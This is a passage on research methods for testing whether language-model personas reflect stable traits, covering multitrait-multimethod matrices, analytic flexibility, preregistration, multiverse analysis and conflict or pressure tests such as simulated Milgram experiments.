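The main study varies only one trait, so it can't show whether the model keeps agreeableness separate from other traits. Researchers can test this by measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959.

Suppose the researchers write 100 characters who vary independently in agreeableness and openness. The model plays each one, fills in a questionnaire and makes choices in everyday situations. The invented correlations are:

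| | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Openness, questionnaire | Agreeableness, choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, questionnaire | 0.40 | | |
| Agreeableness, choices | 0.50 | 0.15 | |
| Openness, choices | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The correlations for the same trait across methods (0.50 and 0.45) meet three requirements. They are clearly above zero, and they exceed the correlations between different traits across methods (0.15 and 0.10). They also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.40 and 0.35), which is the hardest requirement to meet. If the questionnaire scores for the two traits had correlated at 0.70, the questionnaire might mostly be measuring a habit of agreeing with statements or sounding pleasant.

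Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied these criteria to 75 public figures and fictional characters. Four models played each character and answered a questionnaire, multiple-choice situations and open questions that measured six narrow traits. In 99% of tests, scores for the same trait correlated significantly across methods, but only 68% of tests met all three criteria. Respectfulness, which is part of agreeableness, always passed. In just 18% of tests of creative imagination, its correlation across methods exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

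The matrix is a much stricter check than comparing two questionnaires, whose wording may overlap. But it still can't distinguish a trait from the effect of a persona prompt that the model uses each time it answers. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that all their scores come from the same model, so a shared style could explain some of the agreement.

### Choosing the prompts before seeing the results

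A researcher running this study has to choose the models, wordings, sampling settings and rules for reading the answers. Different reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions, a problem known as analytic flexibility. The problem is worse with language models than with people because trying another version takes very little time or money.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured the problem by simulating 85 real survey participants in 252 ways. The versions differed in the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were grouped. Versions that matched the human data well in one respect often matched it poorly in another. Cummins then repeated part of a well-known simulation study in 66 ways. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could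 have reported either a failure or an impressive success, depending on the version.

The remedy is preregistration, or publicly recording the plan before collecting the main data. For the sharing study, the plan would include every prompt, the exact model versions, the expected direction for each held-out task and the 5-point margin. Lin suggests preregistering in two steps, with one plan for developing and testing the prompts and a later one for the final experiment. Researchers should also report the prompts they tried and dropped.

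The plan should also name a few primary contrasts. With nine prompt conditions and four outcomes, the study allows dozens of comparisons. Even if none of the tested effects exist, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The primary contrasts could be the total effect, the effect with neutral wording, the held-out effect and the spillover, with a statistical correction for testing all four. The other comparisons would be exploratory.

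Preregistered wordings and settings can still be wrong, so researchers can also run a multiverse analysis, which repeats the study under every reasonable combination of choices and reports the whole range of results. If the neutral persona lowers sharing by 25 to 45 points across all combinations, the choice of combination matters little. A range from 0 to 45 would mean that the result depends on decisions the researchers can't fully justify.

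### What behavior alone cannot separate

A capable model could pass every test in this design by following an instruction it has inferred. From a few past choices, it could infer that it should act as someone who puts their own convenience first. That instruction covers every task, so the model could use it to work out what such a person would do with the tokens and the shift swap, and to treat the calendar layout as irrelevant.

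Adding more held-out tasks would not show whether a model has a disposition or is acting out a trait, because both explanations predict the same behavior. The better a model understands people, the more completely it can act out a trait. The design can still rule out the explanations that the model is following a narrow instruction, matching words or relying on a crude stereotype.

One response is that the distinction no longer matters in that case. People also acquire dispositions by following instructions. A new nurse may be patient with difficult people only because a supervisor insists on it, but if the nurse is still patient everywhere years later, nobody would call that mere obedience. A trait effect, as defined here, is a pattern of behavior, and the model has produced the whole pattern. A social scientist who uses the same prompt throughout a simulation would get the same predictions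 whichever explanation is correct.

That argument is convincing only for situations like the ones in the study. An inferred instruction depends on what the model thinks the prompt's writer wants, so the model may stop following it after learning more about that. Suppose a later message says that the description was included by mistake and should be disregarded. If sharing returns from 34% to 68%, the model was treating the persona as a request that could be withdrawn. People can't usually drop a selfish disposition because someone withdraws a description of it. However, this is a harsh test for a trait that exists only through a prompt. A disposition created by training might survive it, as part of the effect of thinking–feeling training survived an opposing prompt.

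Tasks that put two parts of a trait in conflict can also reveal effects that ordinary tasks miss. Lin describes simulations of the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders the subject to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. Models with a highly agreeable persona disobeyed much earlier than models with no persona, and many quit before the victim showed distress. At that point, the least agreeable models were still obeying. Agreeable people tend to be both compliant and compassionate, so a study of everyday favors could not have shown which tendency the models would follow when the two conflicted.

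The sharing game could also include pressure. The recipient might plead for an equal split over 20 messages, and the model would decide again after each one. A persona could give way because the pleading works, or fade because its description is now far back in the conversation. Lin notes that recent text can outweigh earlier text in long exchanges. The control would be an equally long conversation about something else.

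These tests show how easily the behavior changes, which matters outside the laboratory. A company that gives its negotiating agent a firm personality needs to know whether a customer can remove that personality with one sentence, and tests with only cooperative customers would not reveal this. Changes in behavior do not settle whether a model really has a disposition, since people also act out of character when someone asks, pleads or pays.
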